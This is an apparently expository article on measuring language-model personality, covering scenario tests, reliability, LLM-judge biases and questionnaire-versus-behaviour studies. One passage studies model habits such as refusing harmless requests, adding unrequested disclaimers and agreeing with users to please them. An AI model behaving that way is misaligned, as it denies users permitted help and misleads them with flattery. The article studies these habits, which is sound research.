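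A scenario can also reveal too little about a trait. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared writing prompts given to people. Prompts designed to draw out trait-relevant information gave more valid scores than generic ones because people's answers contained more of that information.

The tester sends each scenario to the model several times, in a new conversation each time, because a model that spots the missing name once may overlook it the next time. Raters then receive the scenario, the reply, a definition of the trait and a scale with anchors, which describe what particular ratings mean. If the definition of conscientiousness is "care, order and thoroughness in carrying out a task", the anchors might be:

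| Rating | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves out part of the task or makes up missing information |
| 3 | Does what the user asked but checks nothing |
| 5 | Checks the information, points out problems that matter and makes them easy to fix |

With these anchors, raters could score two replies about the lunch as follows:

| Reply | Rating | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "The email is below, with everyone's dietary needs. You say 14 guests but I count 13 names, so I've left the number blank. Who's missing? With a five o'clock deadline, it may be safer to phone as well." | 5 | Finds the discrepancy, doesn't guess, and takes the deadline into account |
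| "Here you go! 'Hello, we'd love lunch for 14 on Saturday. A few of us have allergies. Thank you so much!' Have a wonderful time!" | 1 | Leaves out the dietary needs and repeats a number that may be wrong |

The second reply is warmer, and a rater who likes its tone may be tempted to add a point, so raters should judge one trait at a time. A third reply that included headings, a seating plan and advice on parking but missed the discrepancy would score no more than a 3 on this scale.

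The tester also hides the model's name, deletes phrases that identify the model, and shuffles the replies of all the models together. Finally, the tester averages the ratings of each reply, then the replies to each scenario, and then the scenarios, so that every scenario has the same weight. The scenario averages are worth keeping because an overall mean of 3 can come from a model that is moderately careful everywhere or from one that is meticulous with numbers and careless with dates.

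### Vignette tests and LMLPA

An early version of this method was the vignette test, in which the respondent reads a short description of a situation and writes what they would do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, took five vignettes from earlier research on the Big Five and gave them to nine models. Two of the nine, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, also served as judges and rated the replies from 1 to 5. The judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of .86. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the weighted form penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

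Mixtral 8x7B scored the maximum of 5 for extraversion on its vignette, but only 2 on a questionnaire. Each trait had only one vignette, so the score may describe little more than the model's reply to that situation. The scale also could not distinguish between strong and even stronger expressions of a trait. When Li, Huang and colleagues added detailed persona prompts, nearly all the vignette scores rose to about 5.

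Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, kept the questionnaire but had models answer it in prose. With advice from five psychologists, they turned the 44 BFI items into open questions about how the model uses language. For example, the item about generating enthusiasm became a question about how much the model uses exclamation points or expresses strong positive emotions. The model had to answer in one sentence that included "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" and gave a reason. An AI rater then converted the sentence into a number from 1 to 5.

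Free-text replies can prevent some misunderstandings of a model's answers. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to what extent it wrote disrespectful text, it answered "never". After they reversed the order of the frequency words in the prompt, it answered that it "always" strove to be respectful. A rater who reads both full sentences can see that they mean the same thing. With this case corrected, reversing the words changed 7 of the 44 answers, for a weighted kappa of .73. Reversing the scale of the original BFI changed 16 answers, for a kappa of only .40.

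GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the sentences correlated between .83 and .88 with those of three human raters. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo can judge personality, since a word such as "often" nearly determines the rating. LMLPA is also still a self-report. A model that answers that it rarely uses exclamation points may use them constantly, and a scenario would let the tester count them. One adapted item is about how efficiently the model uses its training data, which it has no obvious way to observe.

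To test the questionnaire's structure, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo portray 250 respondents. The five alphas ranged from .87 to .94, but the items that rose and fell together formed four groups instead of five. Most conscientiousness items grouped with either openness or neuroticism. In another test, the researchers told models to be very cold, rude and selfish, but the models still mostly scored 2 or 3 for agreeableness. The models may have softened the character, or the AI rater may have rated their replies too high. Human ratings of the same sentences would have helped distinguish these explanations.

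### How many scenarios a score needs

The more scenarios a test has, the less a score depends on which ones the tester happened to write. If every model answers the same scenarios, the reliability of the differences between models is

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_m}{V_m + \dfrac{V_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{V_e}{n_s n_r}}$$

Here *V<sub>m</sub>* is the variance between models' long-run averages. *V<sub>ms</sub>* is the variance from particular combinations of model and scenario, as when a model is careful with guest lists but careless with travel plans. *V<sub>e</sub>* is the residual variance, from random differences between replies and between ratings. *n<sub>s</sub>* is the number of scenarios, and *n<sub>r</sub>* is the number of replies per scenario.

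For illustration, suppose the three variances are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.60, and the tester collects five replies per scenario. With five scenarios, the reliability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.08 + 0.024), or about .49. The table uses the same invented variances and adds the standard error, the typical error in a model's score on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Scenarios | Reliability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .16 | 0.72 |
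| 5 | .49 | 0.32 |
| 10 | .66 | 0.23 |
| 20 | .79 | 0.16 |
| 40 | .88 | 0.11 |

A variance of 0.10 between models corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.32 points, so with five scenarios the error is as large as the typical difference the tester wants to detect. With only one scenario per trait, the error would be much larger.

Collecting more replies to the same scenarios improves reliability much less than adding scenarios. Even with unlimited replies, five scenarios would only reach a reliability of .56, because repetition doesn't reduce the variance that arises when differences between models change from one scenario to another. With 25 replies per model, one reply to each of 25 scenarios gives .71, compared with .49 for five replies to each of five scenarios. Repeated replies still show how much a model varies within one scenario.

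Real variances could be different, so a tester needs a pilot study to estimate them. If the variance from combinations were 0.05 instead of 0.40, five scenarios would give a reliability of .75. However, 0.40 is plausible given how often models' choices in TRAIT varied between scenarios. The formula also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations of interest. Forty scenarios about office work could give a very reliable score, but a tester might learn little from it about how a model handles a family quarrel.

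### Testing judges on people with known scores

If 20 models each reply five times to 40 scenarios, there are 4,000 replies to rate for a single trait, so researchers often use LLM judges. Researchers can test such a judge on text by people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated people from their Facebook posts, and the ratings correlated .29 on average with the users' self-reports.

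Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got better results with seven commercial models and no task-specific training. Some participants recorded their spontaneous stream of thought, and others kept daily video diaries. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) reports a correlation of .415 between the models' ratings and self-reports for the streams of thought. Wright and colleagues found that the average of several models' ratings agreed with self-reports better than a single model's ratings did. The ratings also predicted participants' daily behaviour and mental health.

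University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that AI matched people's self-ratings as well as their close family and friends do, or better. It also says that the study didn't test AI against the judgments of friends or family. The comparison uses benchmarks from other research, so it doesn't show that an AI judge would beat a friend who knew the same person.

*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 adults, who each spoke for about 15 minutes about the previous day and about difficult and positive experiences. Every correlation between model ratings and the adults' self-reports was below .26. For GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation was .25 for conscientiousness, .13 for agreeableness, and below .07 for the other three traits. Asking the model to reason about the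 speaker's tone and wording before giving a score didn't help.

Several differences between the studies probably contributed:

| | Wright and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people talked about | Whatever was on their minds, or their day | Set questions, many about stressful events |
| Judge | Seven models, with the best results from averaging | One model |
| Task for the judge | Answer personality questions as the person would | Give one number per trait |
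| Self-report | Big Five scales | A questionnaire with 10 items for five traits |

The set questions may make personality harder to detect because the answers also reflect the speaker's circumstances. A firefighter who describes a frightening call-out will use fearful language whether or not he is an anxious person. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar explanation in a follow-up study, suggesting that unconstrained narratives may be easier to score than semistructured interviews.

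Their short questionnaire also adds noise. Its alphas ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness, and an unreliable measure multiplies any correlation by roughly the square root of its reliability. A true correlation of .415 would fall to about .35 with an alpha of .69 and to about .27 with an alpha of .43. GPT-4.1 mini's correlation for openness was .02, so noise in the questionnaire explains only part of the gap.

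The follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), shows that a newer judge, GPT-5 mini, didn't solve the problem. Its highest correlation was .16. On a scale from 1 to 5, its ratings of conscientiousness and agreeableness were off by more than 1.4 points on average. Giving every participant the sample average would have produced smaller errors, because the standard deviations of these traits were only 1.30 and 1.13.

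Training a model on some of the interviews and their scores made a large difference. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached correlations of .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness, though its correlation for openness was slightly negative. The interviews therefore contained information that predicted the scores, but that information wasn't necessarily about personality. The sample combined firefighters, students, people with multiple sclerosis and others from five earlier studies. If average scores differed between these groups, a trained model could do well just by recognising a speaker's group.

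The results also depended on details of the analysis. Both interview studies fitted a simple regression to the same OpenAI embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text), but the correlation for conscientiousness was .07 in the first study and .48 in the second. Each study used a single test group of about 100 people, so these figures are imprecise.

The judge's task is to correctly describe the behaviour in a model's reply to a scenario, since no self-report could serve as the truth. This may be easier than predicting a self-report. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to reproduce direct ratings of people's answers, the correlations averaged .83. Scoring without such training was the weakest of the methods they compared, so the .83 doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot with a short judging prompt.

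### Reading traits that another model has written

Judges do much better on text that a language model has written to fit a personality. Wigler and colleagues started with 290 people's answers to a 60-item questionnaire on the six HEXACO traits. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a description of about 1,000 words, and GPT-4.1 played that character in a 24-turn life-story interview. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read only the interview and filled in the same questionnaire. Its scores correlated .75 on average with the person's own.

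A search of about 2.3 million words of interviews found no sentence that closely reproduced a questionnaire item, so the judges weren't simply spotting copied items. Two other models, given an interview and five personality descriptions with the biographical details removed, also picked the right description about 79% of the time.

However, .75 is not an estimate of how well the judge would rate people from their text. The writing model was given a detailed description to express, and it may show "organised" through the same stock signs that another model looks for. An organised person may never mention being organised. Wigler and colleagues say their result isn't directly comparable with results on human text.

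They also compared the invented interviews with recorded conversations of the same participants. LLM raters scored both for ten features, such as warmth and humour, and the scores for nine of them correlated significantly between the two. This is better evidence that the interviews resemble real behaviour, although the character descriptions included biographical facts from the conversations, which could explain some of the similarity. Two of the raters agreed well on the invented interviews (intraclass correlation .76) but less well on the real conversations (.57). High agreement on model-written text may therefore partly reflect how plainly the text shows traits.

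### Length, self-preference and default impressions

LLM judges tend to favour longer answers when they grade for quality. In a personality rating, the same tendency could make a wordy model look more conscientious or extraverted. But longer replies also give a rater more evidence, so length can't simply be ignored. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, which tested a chatbot interviewer on people, warns that short answers without context can limit the accuracy of the scores.

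A tester can test for length bias by writing a shorter version of a long reply that keeps every check, question and decision. If the conscientiousness rating drops, the judge was rewarding length. Setting a word limit for all models is simpler, but it hides a real difference between a model that explains everything and one that answers in one line.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that resembles its own. A favourable Big Five rating would probably be high on every trait except neuroticism. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce this bias by having a Google model judge text by an OpenAI model. In the vignette test, by contrast, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rated their own replies along with the others.

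Hiding the model's name doesn't prevent self-preference, because a judge can still favor phrasing like its own. It is better to have judges from several companies rate every model. Suppose an OpenAI judge gives an OpenAI model 4.2 for agreeableness and an Anthropic model 3.9, while an Anthropic judge gives the reverse. The two models' averages are equal, and the opposite ratings reveal the bias. With only the OpenAI judge, a tester would have reported a difference of 0.3 points. Adding scenarios wouldn't have corrected this, because the reliability formula counts a judge's consistent bias toward one model as a real difference between models.

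A judge may also have default ratings that it gives when the text contains no evidence of personality. To measure this, Wigler and colleagues had models write life stories without any personality description and checked which traits the judge assigned to the writer. They concluded that judges have such defaults but largely overcome them when the text expresses a clear personality. Most replies by ordinary assistants don't express one, so defaults may affect scenario ratings more.

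Nagao and colleagues instructed their judge to choose 3 whenever the evidence was weak or unclear. This discourages guessing, but a 3 can mean either a moderate level of the trait or no evidence at all. With a separate mark for "no evidence", the tester could distinguish the two and see which scenarios to replace.

### Role and style

The same study shows how much a rating can change when the trait instructions stay the same. Nagao and colleagues call their approach interactionist, after the view in psychology that behaviour arises from traits and situations together. They had GPT-5.2 take part in conversations of 10 turns and varied three parts of its prompt:

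- **Personality:** no trait, or a high level of one of the Big Five
- **Role:** a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop, or a customer there
- **Style:** no instruction, as emotional as possible, or as rational as possible

This gives 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. For each combination, the researchers collected 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese, for a total of 1,080 in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the speaker on all five traits from 1 to 5.

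For each trait, the researchers compared dialogues whose prompt assigned that trait with dialogues whose prompt assigned no trait. The table gives ω², the estimated share of the variance in the English ratings due to each part of the prompt. Combinations of the parts and differences between repeated dialogues account for the rest.

| Rated trait | Assigned trait | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
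| Openness | .31 | .25 | .04 |
| Conscientiousness | .07 | .09 | .41 |
| Extraversion | .21 | .19 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .12 | .07 | .40 |
| Neuroticism | .68 | .08 | .05 |

For conscientiousness, the style instruction mattered about six times as much as telling the model to be organised, reliable and thorough. The exact shares depend on how strong each instruction was, and "as emotional as possible" is a strong one. The trait prompts also requested only high levels of each trait, so they may have had little effect on agreeableness if GPT-5.2 was already agreeable.

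Role and style made the model seem to have a personality even when the prompt assigned no trait. The model seemed more conscientious and less open in the shop than in casual chat, probably because buying a microwave gives a speaker a goal and little chance to show imagination. The emotional style raised agreeableness and neuroticism and lowered conscientiousness. The rational style raised conscientiousness and lowered extraversion and openness.

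In two sample dialogues, the style instruction changed the topic as well as the wording. Both began with Mary, the other speaker, asking Alice, played by the model under test, what she would like to talk about. The emotional Alice said she felt overwhelmed and lonely, and Mary comforted her for the rest of the conversation. The rational Alice helped Mary plan her Monday, with deadlines, checkpoints and a formula for ranking tasks. A reader could fairly call the rational Alice more conscientious, but the planning task also gave her more opportunity to show conscientiousness.

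The effects also depended on each other. When the prompt asked for conscientiousness, the emotional style lowered the conscientiousness rating in casual chat but not in the shop. The salesperson role made the personality conditions look much alike, except for neuroticism. A developer who tests an assistant in open chat may therefore find that its traits look different when it works as a salesperson.

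English and Japanese dialogues mostly gave similar results. One of the clearest exceptions was emotional chat without an assigned trait, which was rated more neurotic in English. The judge received the same English instructions for both languages, so the difference may come from the dialogues or from how the judge rates Japanese.

In scenario ratings of default assistants, the system prompt has to be the same for every model, and the role in the scenario needs as much thought as the trait. If all the conscientiousness scenarios are about work and all the openness scenarios are casual conversations, the profile will partly reflect that choice of settings.

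### Why agreement between judges is not validity

Nagao and colleagues had a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rate the English dialogues again. They report how well the judges' ratings of individual dialogues correlated, and by how much their averages for the 54 conditions typically differed (the root mean square difference):

| Trait | Correlation | Typical difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .76 | 0.44 |
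| Conscientiousness | .77 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | .82 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | .50 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | .90 | 0.28 |

The two columns measure different things. For extraversion, the judges ordered the dialogues similarly, but their averages were more than half a point apart. This gap is larger than the standard deviation between models in the reliability example, so rating one model with Gemini and another with o3-mini would be a serious mistake. For agreeableness, the averages were close but the correlation was low, perhaps because most speakers were about equally pleasant, which left little variation to correlate.

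The design also partly explains the high correlation for neuroticism. Some speakers were told to be anxious, tense and unstable, and even a crude judge can distinguish them from speakers who weren't. Default assistants differ much less from one another, so judges would probably agree less about them.

Even judges that agree perfectly may not be rating the right thing. They may share a mistake because they learned from similar text or follow the same instructions. In this study, the judging prompt described conscientiousness partly as giving "structured responses" and neuroticism partly as "negative emotional expression". Judges that follow these descriptions will agree, almost by definition, that a rational speaker is conscientious and a distressed one is neurotic.

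Judges can agree with each other much more closely than their ratings track the trait. Suppose a judge's rating is the sum of three independent parts: the trait (variance 0.2), a preference for tidy formatting that all judges share (variance 0.5), and the judge's own random error (variance 0.3). Any two judges' ratings then correlate .70, because the trait and the shared preference make up 0.7 of the total variance of 1. But each judge's ratings correlate with the trait at only √0.2, or about .45. Averaging many judges removes the random error but keeps the shared preference, so the correlation with the trait can't rise above √(0.2/0.7), or about .53.

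Nagao and colleagues accept this limit. They describe their scores as estimates of the personality a reader would perceive, and they call for comparisons with human ratings. Contreras collected such ratings for other models' replies. Tidy formatting may also mislead human raters, so a tester should give them the same anchors and check their ratings too.

A more direct test is to change the behaviour and the style separately. The tester can write the reply about the lunch with and without the missing guest, each as plain text and as a neat list. If the judge's scores depend mainly on whether the reply is a list, they measure formatting, even if they agree closely with another judge's. This matters especially when developers use LLM judges to check whether training has changed a trait, because a model that had only learned to write in numbered steps would appear to have become more conscientious.

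## Whether questionnaires and scenario measures agree

Suppose a model scores 4.6 for agreeableness and 3.9 for conscientiousness on a questionnaire, and 70% and 90% on a scenario test. These scores can't be compared directly because the units differ, so researchers compare rankings. They can check whether both methods rank one model's traits in the same order, which they don't in this example, or whether both rank several models in the same order on one trait. If researchers convert the scores to a common scale, they can also measure the distance between them. These comparisons can give different results. For example, both methods may rate every assistant as more agreeable than neurotic but rank different assistants as the most agreeable.

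### Early comparisons

Ai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, used 180 statements from three questionnaires, two on the Big Five and one on Myers-Briggs types. For each statement, 16 people each described a situation from their own lives and two possible actions, one that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. The researchers condensed these into one situation per statement. Models rated the statement from 1 to 7, then used a similar scale to indicate which of the two actions applied to them.

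Only five of the 12 models gave answers reliable enough to analyse. Within each model, the two sets of 180 ratings had an average rank correlation of .22, compared with .78 among 16 people. GPT-4 reached .56, while the other four were at .23 or lower. Much of the low average therefore comes from weak models that may have struggled with the rating scale. Response bias may also have lowered the average. Action A always fitted the statement, and a model that favoured certain numbers regardless of the actions would show little correlation.

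Both halves of that study were self-reports, one general and one specific. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the self-reports of 500 chatbots, created with various personality designs, with the impressions of people who used them. How well the two matched depended on the task the chatbot and the user were doing together. One likely reason is that some tasks give a trait little chance to show, so a mismatch on those tasks doesn't prove that the self-report was wrong.

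### Replies that people recognised as their own thoughts

Scoring a scenario test requires a key that links replies to traits. GPT-4 produced TRAIT's key, and two people with a professional background in psychology confirmed that its labels looked right. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, instead based their key on which people identified with each reply. They took 104 real queries from chatbot logs, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each from different points of view. About 46 of the 681 participants rated each reply from 1 to 6 for how similar it was to their own thoughts. Participants also answered the BFI-10, a ten-item version of the BFI, and a questionnaire on personal values such as security and tradition. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people identified with it more than disagreeable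 people did.

This can give quite different results from labelling by appearance. When Han and colleagues tested samples from two older datasets of text labelled for values, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels. They also had GPT-4o write replies to express a particular value, and only 11% worked as intended.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used this dataset to compare questionnaires with what models are likely to write. They linked a reply to a trait if people's ratings of the reply correlated at least .30 with those people's scores on the trait, which gave 228 links.

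This threshold is low for groups of 46. A correlation of .30 or more arises by chance about 2% of the time in a group that size, so 520 replies would produce about 11 accidental links per trait, or 56 for all five. Up to a quarter of the 228 links could therefore be accidental. The links for neuroticism are the most doubtful, because they come from only five of the 104 scenarios and could all be due to chance.

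### Scoring by probability

Song and colleagues tested eight open-weight models. Each model rated itself on the BFI-44 and the BFI-10, with the answer scale in both directions. For the other measure, the researchers gave the model a query and calculated how probable it made each of the prepared replies. The score for trait *c* takes two steps, an average within each scenario and then an average over scenarios:

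$$A_{c,s} = \frac{\sum_{r} \ln P(r \mid s)}{n_{c,s}}, \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s} A_{c,s}}{N_c}$$

Here *n<sub>c,s</sub>* is the number of replies in scenario *s* that are linked to the trait, *N<sub>c</sub>* is the number of scenarios with at least one such reply, and *P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability of the whole reply *r*. The sums cover only linked replies and the scenarios that contain them. Suppose agreeableness has two linked replies in one scenario, with log-probabilities of −140 and −160, and one in another, with a log-probability of −170. The scenario averages are −150 and −170, so the score is −160. A score closer to zero means the model is more likely to write such replies.

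The researchers then ranked each model's five traits by each method. The table gives the rank correlations. The last column, calculated from the published trait scores, leaves out neuroticism.

| Model | BFI-44 and BFI-10 | BFI-44 and replies | BFI-10 and replies | BFI-44 and replies, four traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | .30 | .30 | −.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .70 | −.50 | −.80 | −.20 |
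| GPT-OSS 20B | .67 | .60 | .36 | .20 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .90 | .20 | .10 | −.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .92 | .41 | .67 | −.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .90 | .70 | .90 | .40 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .89 | −.50 | −.67 | .00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .21 | .90 | .05 | .80 |
| Average | .77 | .26 | .11 | .00 |

The two questionnaires agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the replies (p = .016). The pattern was similar for the ten personal values, which give a longer and therefore more informative ranking. Two value questionnaires correlated .74 with each other and about .30 with the replies.

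A ranking of five traits contains little information. Swapping two neighbouring traits lowers a perfect correlation to .90, and correlations between random orders have a standard deviation of .50. The figures for single models are therefore nearly meaningless, and even an average over eight models is imprecise.

Neuroticism also has a large influence on these correlations. All eight models gave it their lowest BFI-44 score. Two rankings that agree only on putting neuroticism last, with the other four traits in random order, correlate .50 on average, so the .77 between questionnaires is less impressive than it looks. In the replies, neuroticism came last for every model except Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 30B, the models with correlations of −.50. Without neuroticism, the average agreement between the BFI-44 and the replies is zero, so the small agreement that Song and colleagues found depends on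 the trait with the fewest scenarios.

### Limits of prepared replies

The formula doesn't correct for length, so longer replies score lower. GPT-OSS 120B's scores for agreeableness and extraversion were −197.0 and −197.5, so a small difference in length could reverse their order. When the researchers averaged over each reply's length instead, the correlations with the BFI-44 and BFI-10 were .17 and .14, still far below .77.

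Even after correcting for length, scores for different traits are not directly comparable, because the replies for each trait answer different questions. Replies to a routine request may all be more probable than replies to a painful family dilemma. If most openness replies answer routine requests and most agreeableness replies answer family dilemmas, openness will score higher even if the model has no preference among the five replies to any question. Comparing each linked reply with the other replies to the same question would remove this effect.

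A model might also never write any of the five prepared replies. To check this, Song and colleagues sampled ten replies per scenario from each model and ranked them with the five prepared ones by probability. Across all models, the best prepared reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15. For both Gemma models the median was 11, which means all ten of the model's own replies typically ranked higher. The scores for these models are therefore based on comparing replies they would rarely write.

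The missing pattern in the replies may also come from the dataset rather than the models. On the BFI-44, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variance in a model's answers on average, compared with 9% expected by chance. In the replies, it explained about 2%, no more than chance. But the researchers also found no significant grouping by Big Five trait when they analysed people's ratings of the replies in the same way, though they did find grouping by values. The replies may be too weak a measure of the Big Five to show a consistent trait in anyone.

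### When the wording reveals the trait

Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can identify the trait each item measures. They showed seven of the models an item and a trait definition and asked whether the item measured that trait. The average F1 score, out of 1, was .83 on the BFI-44 and .09 on the scenarios and replies, where the score also covers values. A program that compares just the meanings of texts also matched 77% of the BFI-44 items to the right trait, but only 26% of the replies. Guessing among the five traits would give 20%.

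The replies could have scored low because the trait is hard to detect in them, or because they contain little of it. The researchers therefore rewrote the questionnaire items to be less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". With the rewritten BFI-44, the trait accounted for 24% of the variance, down from 49%, and the share fell in all eight models. Agreement between the questionnaire and the replies increased.

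This is good evidence that obvious wording makes a model's questionnaire answers more consistent. But some of the consistency may have been lost because the new items fit their traits less well. For example, someone who keeps talking long after everyone else has finished may be nervous or rude rather than extraverted. Giving both versions to people would show how much the rewriting reduces consistency among respondents who do have the trait.

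Persona prompts also affected questionnaire scores and replies differently in a study of personal values. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an older person or a left-wing person, and compared the resulting changes with differences between these groups in a European survey. The changes in questionnaire scores roughly matched the direction of the survey differences, with an average cosine similarity of .60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. For the replies, the similarity was −.03. Telling a model to answer as an older person can therefore bring its questionnaire answers closer to older people's without making its replies more like what they would write.

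### Traits taken from model behaviour

A Big Five questionnaire might fail because human traits are the wrong way to describe language models, even if models can describe themselves accurately. To test this, Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested disclaimers and agreeing with users to please them. Of these, 240 were direct statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 were scenarios with four possible replies. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

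Factor analysis of the direct statements produced five scales from 100 of the items. The scales are responsiveness (adapting and engaging), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (original and opinionated answers), and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help). None of them correlated significantly with any BFI-44 trait after correction for multiple comparisons.

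Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings to 300 of the replies, scoring each on all five scales. Three LLM judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the full set, but none of them rated models from its own company. The correlations below show how similarly each pair of measures ordered the 25 models:

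| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to either set of ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was about two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

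Imprecise human ratings don't explain the low correlation with self-report. Different halves of the ratings agreed only moderately, with reliabilities from .31 to .62, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at no more than .55 to .78. Those limits are still well above the observed .09. Guardedness also had the most reliable ratings but one of the lowest correlations with self-report.

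Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40 between the questionnaire and scenario measures. Correcting for unreliability in both measures raises this to .71, but with only 25 models the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words in the replies. If the self-reports do reflect something about the models' verbosity, it seems to be how noticeable their additional material is to a reader, and hardly at all how long their replies are.

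Given these results, human vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the results cover only 20 requests, four for each scale, and a different set might have shown other differences between models.

### Direct questions and scenarios in one test

Contreras also compared how the 25 models ranked on the 240 statements and on the 60 scenarios. Both were self-report measures covering the same 12 kinds of behaviour, but the rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067.

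This affects scenario tests as much as questionnaires. If describing a situation were enough to measure the same trait more accurately, the two formats should have agreed at least a little. The scenario scores were probably imprecise because there were only five scenarios for each kind of behaviour, but imprecision alone would not hide a strong relationship. If the scenarios had a reliability of .49, as in the earlier example of a five-scenario test, and the questionnaire statements were almost perfectly reliable, a true correlation of .50 would still produce an observed correlation of about .35.

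The two formats seem to produce different behaviour. On a questionnaire, a model rates a general claim about itself, such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language". In a scenario, it can choose from four replies that differ in how much they hedge, picking the one that best suits the question. A model that considers plain speech a virtue may agree with the claim and still choose a hedged reply when the facts look uncertain.

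### LLM judges and self-reports

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated .53 with LLM judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings of the same models. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against those judges would have concluded that it worked reasonably well.

If all three measures reflected a single quality and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings would be at least .31, the product of the other two correlations (.53 × .59). The observed correlation was only .18, which suggests that self-reports and judges' ratings share something that people's ratings lack. The models answering the questionnaires and the judge models may have learned a similar idea of how a good assistant sounds from similar text and training. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks did not weaken the correlation between self-reports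 and judges' ratings.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The difference between .53 and .18 was only just significant (p = .042), Contreras did not correct for choosing among five scales, and chance could explain why .18 falls below .31. The judges differed more clearly from people on verbosity. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated .87 with word count, and people's only .44.

### The distance between self-report and decisions

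Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, put questionnaires and decisions on the same scale. They adapted experiments from psychology and behavioural economics into 11 tasks, each for one facet of a Big Five trait. In the task for aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness, the model is buying a plain but functional cup for its desk. It gives the number of extra points, from 0 to 99, that it would pay for an artistic version, then explains its answer in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 rates the number and explanation together from 1 to 5. On 200 responses, its ratings agreed closely with those of four human raters (a weighted kappa of .905).

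The researchers tested the tasks on 47 or 94 Chinese-speaking participants and kept those where participants' decisions correlated with their questionnaire answers for the same facet. The correlations ranged from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness. Over three rounds, the researchers rewrote and retested the tasks that failed, so some of the final correlations may be partly due to chance. Testing the final tasks on a new group of participants would give a fairer estimate.

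To make the scales comparable, the researchers replaced the judge's rating with the questionnaire score that people had at the same percentile. They then computed what they call the knowledge–decision gap:

$$G_{KD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

*K<sub>i</sub>* is the self-reported score for trait *i*, *D<sub>i</sub>* the score from the decisions, and *M* the number of runs, here three. A model whose two scores differ by one point on every trait has a gap of 1. A selection of the results for 14 models, with people for comparison:

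| Respondent | Neuroticism, self-report | Neuroticism, decisions | Conscientiousness, self-report | Conscientiousness, decisions | Gap, all traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.82 | 2.89 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.00 | 2.49 | 3.00 | 2.82 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4o | 2.55 | 3.33 | 3.72 | 3.06 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.22 | 2.93 | 3.92 | 2.61 | 0.505 |
| GLM-5 | 1.08 | 3.39 | 4.97 | 3.76 | 1.789 |
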